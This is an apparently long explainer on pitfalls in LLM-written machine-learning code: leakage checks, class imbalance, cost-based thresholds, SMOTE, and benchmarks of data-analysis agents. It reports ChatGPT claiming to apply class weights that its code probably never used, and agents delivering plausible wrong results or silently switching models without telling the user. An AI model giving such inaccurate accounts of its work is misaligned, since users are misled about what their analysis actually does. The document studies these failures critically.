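A leak usually improves the score, which is what the user was hoping for. If the manager's program reports an AUROC of 0.84, the true figure might be 0.84 or 0.80, and both are believable for customer data. Running the program again gives a similar number because it repeats the leak. Test data would normally expose a bad model, but they can't do so reliably once they have leaked into training. Nam's team could detect the spaceship model's failure only because the competition had withheld outcomes from the agent.

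Leakage is also hard to detect from a written report. Luo's team asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge whether each of 200 research projects contained leakage. Half did, because the researchers had planted it by changing the code and logs. The LLM was right 45.5% of the time when given only the finished paper, which is no better than chance, and 80% of the time when it was also given the code and logs.

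### Checking code for leaks

Researchers have tried two main approaches to finding leaks in code. Static analysis traces how data move through a program without running it. The other approach has a language model read the code. These are some results:

| Detector | Leakage | Precision | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static analysis, Yang and colleagues | All three kinds | 97.6% | 67.8% |
| scicode-lint, using Qwen3-8B | Preprocessing | 65% | 100% |
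| scicode-lint, using Qwen3-8B | Multi-test | 80% | 18% |
| GPT, no examples in the prompt | All three kinds | 6% | 38% |
| GPT, three examples per class | All three kinds | 19% | 52% |
| CodeBERT, trained for the task | All three kinds | 86% | 70% |

The scicode-lint figures come from *scicode-lint* (Samsonau, 2026), which describes a tool that asks a small LLM on the user's own computer a separate question about each possible fault. Samsonau tested it on notebooks labelled by Yang's team, and it found no overlap leakage. The last three rows come from *Data leakage detection in machine learning code* (Alturayeif and Hassine, 2025), which tested snippets of Kaggle code. Only 6% of the snippets leaked, so a detector that flagged snippets at random would also have a precision of about 6%. GPT without examples was therefore useless, perhaps partly because a single snippet often doesn't show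 where the data is split. CodeBERT, a much smaller model, did far better after training on about 700 labelled snippets and altered copies of them.

None of these tests used a current leading LLM, which would probably do better, but false alarms would still be a problem wherever leaks are rare. In Luo's test, Gemini caught 83% of the leaky projects and wrongly flagged 22% of the clean ones. With half the projects leaking, 79% of those it flagged would have leaks, but if only 6% leaked, that share would fall to 19%.

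Some tools also offer repairs. *LeakageDetector 2.0* (Truong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents an extension for a popular code editor that can move the split above the preparation steps or swap in the correct training rows. For multi-test leakage, the extension inserts a placeholder called `load_test_data()`. The user must then supply new test data, because once a program has used the test rows to choose a model, no change to the code can make them unseen again.

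The manager can avoid needing new data by moving a random fifth of the customer records into a separate file before opening the chatbot. When the program is finished, the manager scores its model on that file only once.

Another check needs no spare data. It shuffles the outcomes among the customers, so that nothing in the file can predict them:

```python
customers = pd.read_csv("customers.csv")
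customers["left"] = customers["left"].sample(frac=1).to_numpy()
customers.to_csv("shuffled.csv", index=False)
```

The manager then runs the entire generated program on `shuffled.csv`. The AUROC should be close to 0.5. If it's 0.7 on a file of several thousand customers, the program is almost certainly leaking. This test works well for overlap leakage and for columns built from the outcome, but less well for choosing the best of several models, which raises the shuffled score only slightly.

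Neither check can catch a column that reveals the outcome. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026), an audit of a public dataset on phone customers who leave, lists variables recorded after the outcome among the recurring causes of leakage. If the manager's file has a column for the date of the final invoice, only customers who left will have an entry there. A model that uses this column will do very well on the test rows and the separate file, but fail on current customers, who have no final invoice yet. The code may be flawless, so only someone who knows when the company fills in that column can spot the fault.

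## Class imbalance: what the code does when nobody mentions it

A program can read the file correctly, keep its test data separate and still miss most of the cases the user cares about. A common reason is class imbalance, where one outcome is much rarer than the other. Accuracy doesn't reveal the missed cases. Predicting "stays" for everybody scored 0.90 for the phone company, and it would score 0.99 if only one customer in a hundred left.

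The manager didn't mention how many customers leave, and a beginner may not know that it matters. The program therefore uses defaults. It splits the rows without regard to the outcome, gives every row the same weight, uses a decision threshold of 0.5 and prints the accuracy. These choices are reasonable when the outcomes are equally common, but any of them can cause trouble when one outcome is rare.

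### A cancer test with an accuracy of 0.985

Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues gave ChatGPT four clinical datasets in 2023, and the one on oesophageal cancer was by far the most imbalanced. It came from *Machine learning-based automated sponge cytology for screening of oesophageal squamous cell carcinoma* (2023), which aimed to find the disease early without giving everybody an endoscopy. A sponge collects cells from the oesophagus, and a model combines the cells' features with known risk factors to identify the people who need an endoscopy.

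The test data covered 6,698 people, about 2% of whom had cancer or a high-grade lesion. The published figures fit a count of about 130 such cases, which gives these approximate results:

| Predictive model | Sensitivity | Specificity | Cases found | Cases missed | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original study | 0.945 | 0.919 | 123 | 7 | 532 | 0.92 |
| ChatGPT | 0.457 | 0.995 | 59 | 71 | 33 | 0.985 |
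| Data scientist | 0.497 | 0.996 | 65 | 65 | 26 | 0.986 |
| Flagging nobody | 0 | 1 | 0 | 130 | 0 | 0.98 |

ChatGPT's model had an AUROC of 0.979, but it would have classified more than half of the people with the disease as not needing an endoscopy. The original study's model detected nearly all of them, but its accuracy was lower than if it had flagged nobody. Anyone who chose between the two by accuracy would have picked a bad model for screening.

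The original model found 64 more cases than ChatGPT's but raised about 500 more false alarms, or roughly eight unnecessary endoscopies for each additional case. Most doctors would probably accept that for a cancer that is so dangerous when found late, but somebody has to make the comparison, and it can't be made from accuracy alone.

### Measures for rare outcomes

Sensitivity and precision together show the problem that accuracy hides. Specificity on its own is less helpful because the healthy group is so large. Only about 19% of the people the original model flagged were ill, even though its specificity was 0.919. AUROC has the same weakness because it also measures false alarms as a share of all healthy people.

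Researchers who study rare outcomes often report AUPRC, the area under a curve that plots precision against sensitivity at every threshold. A random ranking scores about the share of positive cases, which is 0.02 for the oesophageal data, so 0.5 would be a large improvement. Researchers can also report balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. A model that flags nobody scores 0.5, ChatGPT's model scores 0.73 and the original model scores 0.93.

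F1 is a common recommendation for imbalanced data, but it can mislead when most cases are positive. In the hearing-loss dataset from the same study, 77% of the people in the test data were positive, so labelling everyone positive would give an accuracy of 0.77 and an F1 of about 0.87. ChatGPT's model did no better on either measure, with an accuracy of 0.767 and an F1 of 0.845. The data scientist's model (0.860) and the originally published model (0.861) also had a lower F1 than labelling everyone positive. A generated program should therefore print the score from always predicting the same class next to its model's score, which scikit-learn's `DummyClassifier` makes easy.

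The number of rare cases in the test data also matters. Suppose a file has 1,000 customers and only 10 of them left. A random quarter of the rows contains no leavers at all about once in 18 splits, and sensitivity then has no meaning. Stratified splitting keeps the proportions of the classes the same in both parts:

```python
train_x, test_x, train_y, test_y = train_test_split(
    details, customers["left"], stratify=customers["left"])
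```

This takes no extra effort and belongs in almost every program that splits rows at random to predict a category, but it can't make up for a lack of cases. Here it puts two or three leavers in the test data, so finding one more raises the sensitivity by at least 33 percentage points. Even with about 130 cases in the oesophageal data, the 95% confidence interval for ChatGPT's sensitivity ran from 0.37 to 0.54.

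### Choosing a threshold from the costs of errors

The simplest remedy for a model that flags too few cases is to lower the decision threshold. How far to lower it depends on how serious a false alarm is compared with a missed case.

Suppose a customer will leave with probability $p$, and the company is deciding whether to offer a discount. If it makes the offer to somebody who would have stayed anyway, it wastes an amount $C_{\text{false alarm}}$. If it does nothing and the customer leaves, it loses $C_{\text{miss}}$. The expected cost of making the offer is $(1-p)\,C_{\text{false alarm}}$, and the expected cost of doing nothing is $p\,C_{\text{miss}}$. Making the offer is cheaper when

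$$(1-p)\,C_{\text{false alarm}} < p\,C_{\text{miss}}$$

and solving for $p$ gives the threshold:

$$p > \frac{C_{\text{false alarm}}}{C_{\text{false alarm}} + C_{\text{miss}}}$$

If a wasted discount costs 10 euros and a lost customer 90, the company should offer the discount to every customer whose probability of leaving is above 0.1. The default threshold of 0.5 is right only if both errors are equally bad, which is rarely true when predicting cancer, fraud or lost customers. In *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) explain that a threshold of 0.1 means accepting up to nine false alarms for each case found.

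In code, this takes a few lines and leaves the training unchanged:

```python
chance = model.predict_proba(test_x)[:, 1]
flagged = chance >= 10 / (10 + 90)
print(pd.crosstab(test_y, flagged))
```

The last line prints the counts of hits, misses, false alarms and correct dismissals. The program sets the threshold from the costs, not the test data, so choosing it causes no leakage. An LLM can easily write these lines, but the 10 and the 90 have to come from the user.

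The formula also assumes that the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about 10% of the customers with a predicted probability of 0.1 really leave. Many popular remedies for class imbalance break this calibration.

### What weighting does to the probabilities

A class weight makes errors on one class count for more during training. In scikit-learn, `class_weight="balanced"` weights each class in inverse proportion to its size. With 900 stayers and 100 leavers, each leaver counts nine times as much as a stayer.

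Take 100 customers whose recorded details are identical, 10 of whom leave. With a weight of 9, the 10 leavers count as 90 and the 90 stayers still count as 90, so the model estimates a probability of 0.5. In general, if the rare class has weight $r$, a true probability $p$ becomes

$$p' = \frac{rp}{rp + 1 - p}$$

For $r = 9$, the formula gives:

| True probability | Probability after weighting |
|---|---|
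| 0.01 | 0.08 |
| 0.05 | 0.32 |
| 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 0.30 | 0.79 |
| 0.50 | 0.90 |

The order of the customers stays the same, so in theory the AUROC doesn't change. The set of customers flagged at the default threshold does change, because $p'$ exceeds 0.5 exactly when $p$ exceeds $1/(1+r)$. Training with a weight of 9 and keeping the threshold at 0.5 therefore flags the same customers as training without weights and using a threshold of 0.1.

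By the cost formula, that threshold is right if a miss costs nine times as much as a false alarm. Balanced weights therefore assume a cost ratio based only on the class sizes. If 10% of customers leave, the code treats a missed leaver as nine times as bad as a wasted discount, and if 1% leave, as 99 times as bad. The ratio of the company's actual losses may be very different.

Resampling has much the same effect. Random oversampling duplicates rows from the rare class until the classes are equally large, which amounts to weighting those rows. Random undersampling deletes rows from the common class instead, which shifts the probabilities in the same way but also discards most of the data. With 900 stayers and 100 leavers, the model would train on 200 rows.

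Real models follow the formula only roughly, because it describes a model that estimates the proportion of positive cases among similar rows. A flexible model may instead fit its training rows almost perfectly, and weights then make less difference because there are few errors to multiply. The manager's random forest is this kind of model, since by default its trees grow until they can hardly be split further. Adding `class_weight="balanced"` may therefore change its predictions much less than a beginner would expect.

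### SMOTE, and why it belongs after the split

SMOTE, short for synthetic minority oversampling technique, invents new rare rows instead of copying old ones. For a rare row $x$, it finds the nearest other rare rows (usually five), picks one of them, $x'$, and creates

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + u\,(x' - x)$$

where $u$ is a random number between 0 and 1. If one leaver is 30 years old and pays 20 euros a month, another is 40 and pays 50, and $u$ is 0.3, the invented leaver is 33 and pays 29 euros. This works only with numbers that have meaningful values in between. Once `get_dummies` has turned the type of contract into yes-or-no columns, ordinary SMOTE can create a customer who is 0.3 of the way from a monthly contract to a yearly one. Adapted versions exist for tables that mix numbers and categories.

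SMOTE also offers an easy way to leak test data:

```python
# faulty
x, y = SMOTE().fit_resample(x, y)
train_x, test_x, train_y, test_y = train_test_split(x, y)

# corrected
train_x, test_x, train_y, test_y = train_test_split(x, y, stratify=y)
train_x, train_y = SMOTE().fit_resample(train_x, train_y)
```

Suppose the file has 900 stayers and 100 leavers. The faulty version invents 800 leavers, each from two real ones, so each real leaver is used to make 16 invented rows on average. A random split puts three quarters of these in the training data. For each real leaver in the test data, the training data therefore contain about 12 invented rows made from it, many of which resemble it closely. The test data also contain about 200 invented leavers and only 25 real ones, so the sensitivity mostly measures how well the model detects artificial rows that lie between its training rows.

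Duplicating rows before the split is even worse, because nearly every leaver in the test data then has an exact copy in the training data. A random forest could classify almost all of them correctly even if the columns were pure noise. The check with shuffled outcomes exposes this fault clearly.

Even if no information leaked, the measured precision would be wrong, because the faulty version tests on equal numbers of leavers and stayers. The phone company's model flagged 60% of the leavers and 10% of the stayers, which gave a precision of 0.40. On a balanced test set, the same rates would give 0.86. Someone who relied on that figure would expect 86 of every 100 discounts to reach a leaver, when only 40 would.

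*Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026), a study of ten clinical datasets, correctly resampled only the training data and kept the test data in their original proportions.

### What ChatGPT did about the imbalance

In their paper on ChatGPT's clinical models, Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues state that the tool identified the imbalance in the oesophageal data. Their supplement contains the full conversation, including what happened after that.

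The user's prompt gave some guidance on handling the imbalance, asking for a threshold that maximised the sum of sensitivity and specificity without giving up accuracy. ChatGPT counted the classes, reported that 2.54% of the training cases were positive, and called this a significant imbalance that the modelling had to account for. After a series of errors with non-numeric columns, it said it would set the `class_weight` parameter of its gradient boosting classifier.

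The scikit-learn classifier of that name had no such parameter, although it accepted row weights another way. When the user later asked about the settings, ChatGPT listed only defaults. The final program probably never included the weights, so a user who read only the explanations would have wrongly believed that it corrected for the imbalance.

ChatGPT searched for a better threshold and chose about 0.1, but it searched on the same rows it had used to train the model, which already classified 99.48% of them correctly. A model that has nearly memorised its training cases gives them high probabilities, so a threshold of 0.1 separates them well from the healthy people. New cases tend to get lower probabilities, and many fall below the threshold. When asked about validation data, ChatGPT replied that it had set none aside and that doing so would have been good practice.

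The model itself was much better than its yes-or-no answers. Statisticians measure a threshold by Youden's index $J$, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. For ChatGPT's published result, $J$ is 0.457 + 0.995 − 1 = 0.452. If no threshold gave a higher $J$ than that, the AUROC could be at most

$$1 - \frac{(1-J)^2}{2} = 1 - \frac{0.548^2}{2} \approx 0.85$$

The actual AUROC was 0.979, so at least one threshold must have a $J$ of 0.795 or more. At that threshold, the model would have found at least 79% of the cases and raised false alarms for at most 21% of the healthy people, and it probably did better than that. The paper's methods section gives Youden's criterion as the basis for the threshold, but the published sensitivity and specificity can't be the best point on this curve by that criterion.

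The data scientist's model had the same problem. The data scientist weighted the rare cases in inverse proportion to their frequency, so each one counted about 38 times as much as a healthy person. In theory, the model should then have flagged anyone with a risk above roughly 2.5%, but its sensitivity was only 0.497. Its 300 trees, with up to 31 leaves each, probably fitted the training data so closely that the weights hardly mattered. The data scientist's and the chatbot's models both ranked patients very well, but each model's labels missed at least half of the people who were ill.

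### Two earlier tests

Older tests of ChatGPT on imbalanced data went worse, though they are weak evidence about current models. For *Testing out ChatGPT's new Code Interpreter*, Clewley (2023) uploaded a Kaggle stroke dataset in July 2023 and accepted the tool's offer to explore, clean, plot and model the data. He found the summaries useful but called the predictive model "garbage". Its coefficients implied that being a child made a stroke more likely, although only 2 of the 687 children in the data had had one. ChatGPT noted that children generally have a lower risk and suggested that imbalance or noise might explain the result.

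That explanation may be only partly right. The model also included age, so the coefficient for children compares them with adults of the same age, who don't exist. A positive value may offset an age effect that is too strong for young people. Either way, ChatGPT identified the result as implausible and still presented it among the main findings. Clewley doesn't report whether the code addressed the imbalance.

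In *Prompt Design through ChatGPT's Zero-Shot Learning Prompts*, Phorah, Sibiya and Sumbwanyambe (2024) had ChatGPT 3.5 write code for predicting whether water is safe to drink. They used eight prompts meant to produce cost-sensitive learning, which treats some errors as worse than others. One prompt explicitly asked for code to handle class imbalance by oversampling, undersampling or weighting. The resulting logistic regression model had an accuracy of 43%, compared with 57% for a model that the researchers had written without any correction. Several other generated models had a precision and recall of 0% because they didn't correctly identify any positive samples.

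A drop in accuracy isn't a failure in itself, since correcting for imbalance often trades accuracy for sensitivity. But here the trade brought no benefit, because the models' AUROC was about 0.5. They distinguished the two kinds of water no better than chance, and no weight or threshold can fix that. The imbalance also seems to have been mild. Models that never predicted the positive class were right 57% of the time, which suggests that the other class made up about 57% of the test rows.

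Another prompt asked for a threshold that balanced sensitivity against specificity. Its results resembled those of a model with 100% precision and 0.5% recall, far from the balance requested. The prompts from Phorah's team included neither the class distribution nor any costs, so ChatGPT wrote cost-sensitive code without that information or access to the data.

### A newer model on fraud data

Fraud detection is a harder test because fraud can be rarer than one case in 500. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, built an agent for this purpose and compared it with other methods, including a single request to Claude Opus 4.7. Claude received a description of the whole dataset and wrote the complete program in one go. The researchers also had three specialists in fraud build models by hand. These are average results on test data over five different splits:

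| Dataset | Share of fraud | F1, Claude | F1, specialists | AUPRC, Claude | AUPRC, specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit Card | 0.17% | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| PaySim (mobile payments) | 0.13% | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| IEEE-CIS (online shopping) | 3.50% | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.84 |
| Elliptic (Bitcoin) | 9.76% | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| TeleGuard (phone fraud) | 1.00% | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

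Claude's single-shot programs ranked last of the six methods overall. Imbalance alone doesn't explain this, because they came close to the specialists on the credit-card data, where fraud is nearly as rare as in PaySim. The program's AUPRC was also low on the IEEE-CIS table, which has 433 columns, many of them mostly empty, so it had more basic problems with the data.

PaySim looks more like the oesophageal case. An AUPRC of 0.91 is high enough that some threshold must give an F1 above 0.7, but the predicted labels had an F1 of only 0.50. The results varied between splits with a standard deviation of 0.32, so a user who ran the program once could have got a good score or a very poor one.

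The comparison doesn't show whether a current model deals with imbalance when nobody mentions it. Chen and colleagues report the scores of Claude's programs but not which remedies they contained, and the description Claude received may have included the share of fraud. Testing this would require giving a model an imbalanced file with a neutral request, then counting how often its code uses a suitable threshold and evaluation metric.

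One run of their own agent, also based on Claude Opus 4.7, overcorrected for the imbalance. Before writing code for the IEEE-CIS data, the agent received a profile showing 27.58 legitimate payments for every fraudulent one. Its code used that number as the weight for fraud and kept the threshold at 0.5. By the formula, this is like flagging every payment with a fraud probability above $1/(1 + 27.58)$, or 3.5%. The program found 83% of the fraud, but only 34% of the payments it flagged were fraudulent.

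The agent then concluded that this combination had caused the false alarms. It lowered the weight to 15 and raised the threshold to 0.55, which together correspond to a probability of about 7.5%. Precision rose to 63%. The revision also added new columns and deeper trees, so the threshold accounts for only part of the gain. The researchers' outline for a first program also included the 0.5 threshold, so the original mistake wasn't entirely Claude's.

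### Should code correct the imbalance automatically?

An LLM could add class weights or SMOTE without asking whenever it spots a rare class. Researchers disagree about whether that would be an improvement.

One argument for correcting class imbalance is that uncorrected models can do badly at the default threshold. In *When Does a Classifier Help an LLM?*, Datta and Prahallad (2026) trained random forests to predict which of 30,000 credit-card clients would default; 22% did. Without correction, the F1 was 0.458. It rose to 0.538 with class weights, 0.537 with random oversampling and 0.511 with SMOTE. Adding synthetic rows from a diffusion model, a much more elaborate generator than SMOTE, gave 0.526. Class weights, which require only a single setting in scikit-learn, did at least as well as the more complicated methods.

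The broadest comparison, *Tabular Imbalanced Learning* (Liu and Luo, 2026), tested more than 40 methods on 57 datasets. No method was consistently best, and which ones worked depended on the data and the available computing power. The paper recommends choosing a method to suit the dataset. This supports having a remedy available but counts against an LLM that uses SMOTE every time.

Medical statisticians have argued against correcting class imbalance. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues simulated 24 situations with 2,000 datasets each and trained logistic regression on the original data and on data balanced by oversampling, undersampling or SMOTE. Balancing never raised the median AUROC, and undersampling often lowered it. The models trained on balanced data also greatly overestimated the risk of the rare outcome.

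Their real-data example was the diagnosis of ovarian tumours in 3,369 women, about 20% of whom had a malignant tumour. The AUROC was 0.79 to 0.80 with or without correction. At a threshold of 0.5, the uncorrected models found only about 30% of the malignant tumours, while the corrected ones found 69% to 75%. But lowering the uncorrected models' threshold to 0.192, the share of malignant tumours in the training data, had about the same effect as correction.

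The errors in the probabilities were almost exactly what the weighting formula predicts. Balancing multiplies the odds, $p/(1-p)$, by $r$, so correcting the probabilities requires subtracting $\ln r$ from the log odds. For the tumour data, $r$ was about 4.2, so the predicted correction was −1.44. The measured corrections ranged from −1.32 to −1.50. In the simulations where 1% of patients had the outcome, $r$ is 99, so a patient with an average risk of 1% would get a predicted risk of 50%.

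Errors of this size can affect treatment. If doctors referred women for specialised surgery whenever the corrected models put their risk of cancer above 30%, they would refer so many healthy women that, by the paper's measure of benefit, referring nobody would be better.

Logistic regression is a simple method, so these results might not have applied to others. Later simulations by Carriero and colleagues, which Andersen and colleagues summarise, covered several machine-learning methods and reached a similar conclusion. They also found that recalibration, which adjusts the probabilities afterwards, couldn't fully correct the problem, although in the earlier simulations it had mostly removed the overall overestimate.

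Andersen's team then tested real data from 605,842 patients, with outcomes such as diabetes, low blood sugar and death in intensive care. The models included neural networks, random forests and gradient boosting. On average, AUROC fell by 0.002 with random oversampling, 0.004 with undersampling and 0.01 with SMOTE, though the drop with undersampling wasn't statistically significant. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), got worse by 0.029 to 0.080. For comparison, predicting a 4% risk for everybody when 4% have the disease gives a Brier score of only 0.038. The team always balanced the classes fully, so a milder correction might do less harm.

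The two sides mostly disagree because they measure different things. F1 at a threshold of 0.5 rewards any change that makes the model flag more cases, as class weights do, but AUROC and calibration don't reward this. Datta and Prahallad didn't try a lower threshold on their uncorrected forest, so their results can't show that the weights achieved anything a lower threshold wouldn't have.

The statisticians' argument seems stronger for ordinary predictions from a table, especially when people will read the probabilities. But they argue for moving the threshold, and leaving everything at its default would be worse than either remedy. In the simulations where 1% of cases had the outcome, the uncorrected models had a median sensitivity of 0% at a threshold of 0.5. If the manager only wants a list of customers to call and can't put a figure on the costs, a program with class weights will probably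 produce a more useful list than one with no remedy. Resampling also has practical uses, such as making a huge dataset small enough to train on.

A user who can't read the code can still find out whether it has changed the balance of the classes. If the outcome is recorded as 0 or 1, two lines compare the average predicted probability with the share of customers who left:

```python
chance = model.predict_proba(test_x)[:, 1]
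print(chance.mean(), test_y.mean())
```

A well-calibrated model's average predicted probability of leaving is close to the share of customers who actually leave. If the average prediction is 0.35 and the actual share is 0.10, the program has probably weighted or resampled the training data. The model may still rank customers well, but if the program gave customers who left 9 times the weight of those who stayed, a predicted 70% chance of leaving corresponds to a real probability of about 21%.

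## Agents that inspect the data and correct their own code

An agent can find out for itself some of what a person who copies code from a chat window has to check alone.

### The loop, step by step

Most data-analysis agents follow a pattern called ReAct, short for "reasoning and acting". The harness around the LLM runs a loop like this:

```python
history = [request]
for step in range(max_steps):
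    reply = llm(history)        # reasoning, then code or a final answer
    if reply.is_final_answer:
        break
    history += [reply, run(reply.code)]
```

Here `run` executes the code and returns everything it printed, including error messages. The LLM gets information about the file only from this text, so it has no count of the customers who left unless the code prints one. The loop continues until the LLM ends it or it reaches the step limit.

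Suppose the manager gives an agent a folder and the same one-line request. The run might go like this:

| Step | What the code does | What comes back | What the agent does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lists the files | `customers.csv` and `customers_2024.csv` | Opens the first one |
| 2 | Prints five lines as plain text | Semicolons between the values, and an outcome column called "churned" | Sets the delimiter and uses that name |
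| 3 | Loads the table and trains a model | An error, because the computer lacks a package | Installs the package |
| 4 | Runs again | An error, because "49,90" isn't a valid number | Sets the comma as the decimal mark |
| 5 | Runs again | Accuracy: 0.90 | Reports the result and stops |

Code written in a single attempt would probably have crashed at the column name. The agent got past all four obstacles, and the manager may never learn of them. Its model scored 0.90, but a model that predicts "stays" for everybody gets the same score on this company's data. The loop ends at step 5 because the output doesn't look like an error. A careful agent would count the leavers it had found, but the loop doesn't require that check.

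### What the loop repairs and what it leaves

The loop is good at fixing errors that stop the program. Missing packages and wrong variable names, which ended many of the single-shot runs in the DREAM study, produce messages that an agent can act on. In *AgenticDataBench* (Sun, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), the best agent combined OpenAI's Codex harness with Kimi-K2.5, an open Chinese model. Only 59.5% of its steps ran successfully, but it finished 99.7% of the tasks because it tried things quickly and used the error messages to change course.

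Its average score was 48.8%, so finishing a task said little about whether the answer was right.

Yan and colleagues tested DS-STAR, an agent that repeatedly checks its plan against its code and results, on 1,054 tasks from three benchmarks. It scored zero on 580 of them, and in 405 of those runs (70%) it returned a plausible but wrong result without reporting a problem. These silent errors made up 42% of all the results it delivered. The agent used DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and a stronger LLM would probably make fewer mistakes, but the agent's checks of its own work didn't catch most of the mistakes in this test.

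An error message also doesn't identify the right repair. One harness in Sun's study, DA-Agent, stopped any step that took longer than a minute. When training on a wide table hit that limit, the agents switched to simpler predictive models. The program then ran, but a user who saw only the final result wouldn't know that the agents had switched models because of the time limit. The quick fixes for stray commas, such as skipping every faulty row, are the same kind of repair.

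Yan's team tried to make silent errors visible. In their system, the agent submits each operation in a structured form, such as "join these two tables on this column", and ordinary software compares it with what earlier steps found in the data. If the agent filters a country column for "United States" but a complete list of the column's values contains only "USA" and "Canada", the software rejects the filter and returns those values. If earlier steps looked at only part of the column, the software allows the filter, since "United States" might appear in the rest. When a join or filter returns no rows, the software sends back details about the values involved, and the agent decides whether an empty result makes sense.

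With the same LLM, silent errors fell from 405 to 289. Faulty transformations, such as bad joins, fell from 12.4% of delivered results to 3.7%, but errors in choosing which data to use fell only from 17.6% to 15.6%. This small change is expected, because no software rule can determine whether the manager counts a paused account as a customer who left.

### Five tests of whole analyses

The library benchmarks give an LLM one function to write. Several newer benchmarks give an agent files and a request, then check what it produces.

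*KramaBench* (2026) covers six fields, including astronomy, law and wildfires, and its data can be unclean or only partly structured. In CODA-BENCH, by Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), the agent gets a question, such as which five genres are most common among TV shows, and must work out which of hundreds of files holds the answer. AgenticDataBench has 102 tasks from Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, and 242 that an LLM generated and experts revised.

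The other two benchmarks each add a difficulty. *DSAgentBench* (Rahman, Islam and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that work on a desktop computer by looking at screenshots, clicking and typing. *LongDS-Bench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests long sessions in which each request builds on earlier ones.

| Benchmark | Tasks and data | How it scores an answer | Best result | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
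| KramaBench | 104 tasks, 1,700 files from 24 sources | Average task score, up to 1 | 0.738, Yan's system with GPT-5.6 Luna | September 2026 |
| CODA-BENCH | 1,009 tasks, on average 980 files to search for each | Must match the reference after rounding and tidying | 61.1%, Mini-SWE-agent with GPT-5.5 | June 2026 |
| AgenticDataBench | 344 tasks, 342 files, 15 domains | Compares tables, predictions, JSON data, charts or text, depending on the task | 48.8%, Codex with Kimi-K2.5 | July 2026 |
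| DSAgentBench | 275 tasks with data from Kaggle, GitHub and other sites | A checking program must give at least 0.95 out of 1 | 56.7%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | August 2026 |
| LongDS-Bench | 68 sessions with 2,225 requests | An LLM compares each answer with the reference | 48.5%, Gemini 3.1 Pro | May 2026 |

For KramaBench, the table gives the best result from runs in which the agent had to find the files itself. None of these scores is a current limit, because developers have since released stronger models, and a single new version can raise scores on these benchmarks substantially. On DSAgentBench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 9.2% of the tasks and Sonnet 4.6 completed 56.7% under the same rules. On KramaBench, DA-Agent's plain loop scored 0.338 with GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from April 2025, and 0.610 with GPT-5.6 Luna.

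Agents' scores should be judged against human performance, which isn't perfect either. Human experts scored 0.768 on KramaBench, only slightly more than the best system. They were well ahead in biomedicine (1.00 against 0.67) and archaeology (0.58 against 0.42), but behind on wildfires (0.66 against 0.76). On DSAgentBench, three people completed 85.1% of the tasks.

The harness matters about as much as the LLM. Yan's team ran GPT-5.6 Luna in seven harnesses, and its scores on KramaBench ranged from 0.221 to 0.738. In Sun's study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 46.6% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent, but 31.6% in Codex, where it often stopped before producing a solution. More rounds don't necessarily help. On CODA-BENCH, GPT-5.5 scored 60.3% in Codex with about 7 rounds per task, and 61.1% in Mini-SWE-agent with about 33.

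DSAgentBench is the least relevant of the five to someone who uploads a file to a chatbot, because much of its difficulty lies in operating a desktop. The open models each completed less than 1% of the tasks, and 97% to 98% of their failures that the team inspected came from mishandling the desktop. Claude Sonnet 4.6's results are more informative about analysis. It completed 63.9% of the tasks that covered a single stage, such as exploring a table, and 51.2% of those that combined several.

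### Where agents go wrong

Zhang and colleagues sorted a random sample of 200 failures on CODA-BENCH by hand. Both LLMs ran in OpenHands, an open-source harness:

| Cause of the failure | GPT-5.5 | Kimi-K2.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Didn't find the right files | 33.0% | 40.7% |
| Misread the question or the data | 16.5% | 12.0% |
| Wrong logic in the analysis | 44.0% | 34.7% |
| Crash, timeout or missing software | 6.5% | 12.6% |

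Only about one in fifteen of GPT-5.5's failures produced an error message. In the largest group of failures, the code ran but did the wrong calculation.

The best agent on CODA-BENCH used exactly the right files in 83.0% of the tasks and answered 61.1% correctly. So in at least 21.9% of the tasks, it used the right files and still gave a wrong answer.

The researchers also tested how much it helps to tell an agent which files to use. On 119 harder tasks, each needing at least two files and more than 30 lines of code, OpenHands with GPT-5.5 solved 44.5% when it had to find the files itself and 68.9% when the prompt gave their exact paths. Naming the files is therefore one of the easiest ways to help an agent, although about three in ten answers were wrong even with the paths.

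The manager has only one spreadsheet and so doesn't face the search problem, and neither do agents tested on small, tidy databases. *An Agentic Approach to Metadata Reasoning* (2026) reports that its system chose the right tables in such tests almost perfectly, with an average F1 of 95.8%, and concludes that these tests don't measure how hard it is to find data in large collections. By comparison, the astronomy part of KramaBench alone has about 1,500 tables.

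Sun's team found that data analysis, which includes checking data, summarising them and calculating statistics, caused more failures than any other category. They also found that some agents couldn't repair their own errors. For example, Codex with Qwen3.5 repeatedly wrote commands with small faults such as a missing quotation mark. Healthcare tasks had the highest rate of failed repairs, because some files were in unusual formats that the agents had trouble reading.

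### More files and bigger files

The evidence that more files make a task harder is weaker than one might expect. Zhang's team compared 30 groups of related datasets, using GPT-5.5 in OpenHands. They measured Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely, −1 if they are exactly reversed, and around 0 if they are unrelated.

| Feature of the environment | Correlation with accuracy | p-value |
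|---|---|---|
| Number of files | −0.27 | 0.148 |
| Share of files that the task needs | 0.47 | below 0.01 |
| Total size of the data | −0.46 | below 0.01 |

The paper concludes that agents struggle mainly to tell relevant files from similar ones, and less with the number of files. This may be right, but the average task needs only 1.3 files, so the share of useful files depends heavily on the total number, and 30 groups are too few to separate the two explanations.

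Size has a clearer effect. Accuracy was fairly stable up to about 3 gigabytes, then fell, and was close to zero for several groups above 8 gigabytes. Few business spreadsheets are nearly that large.

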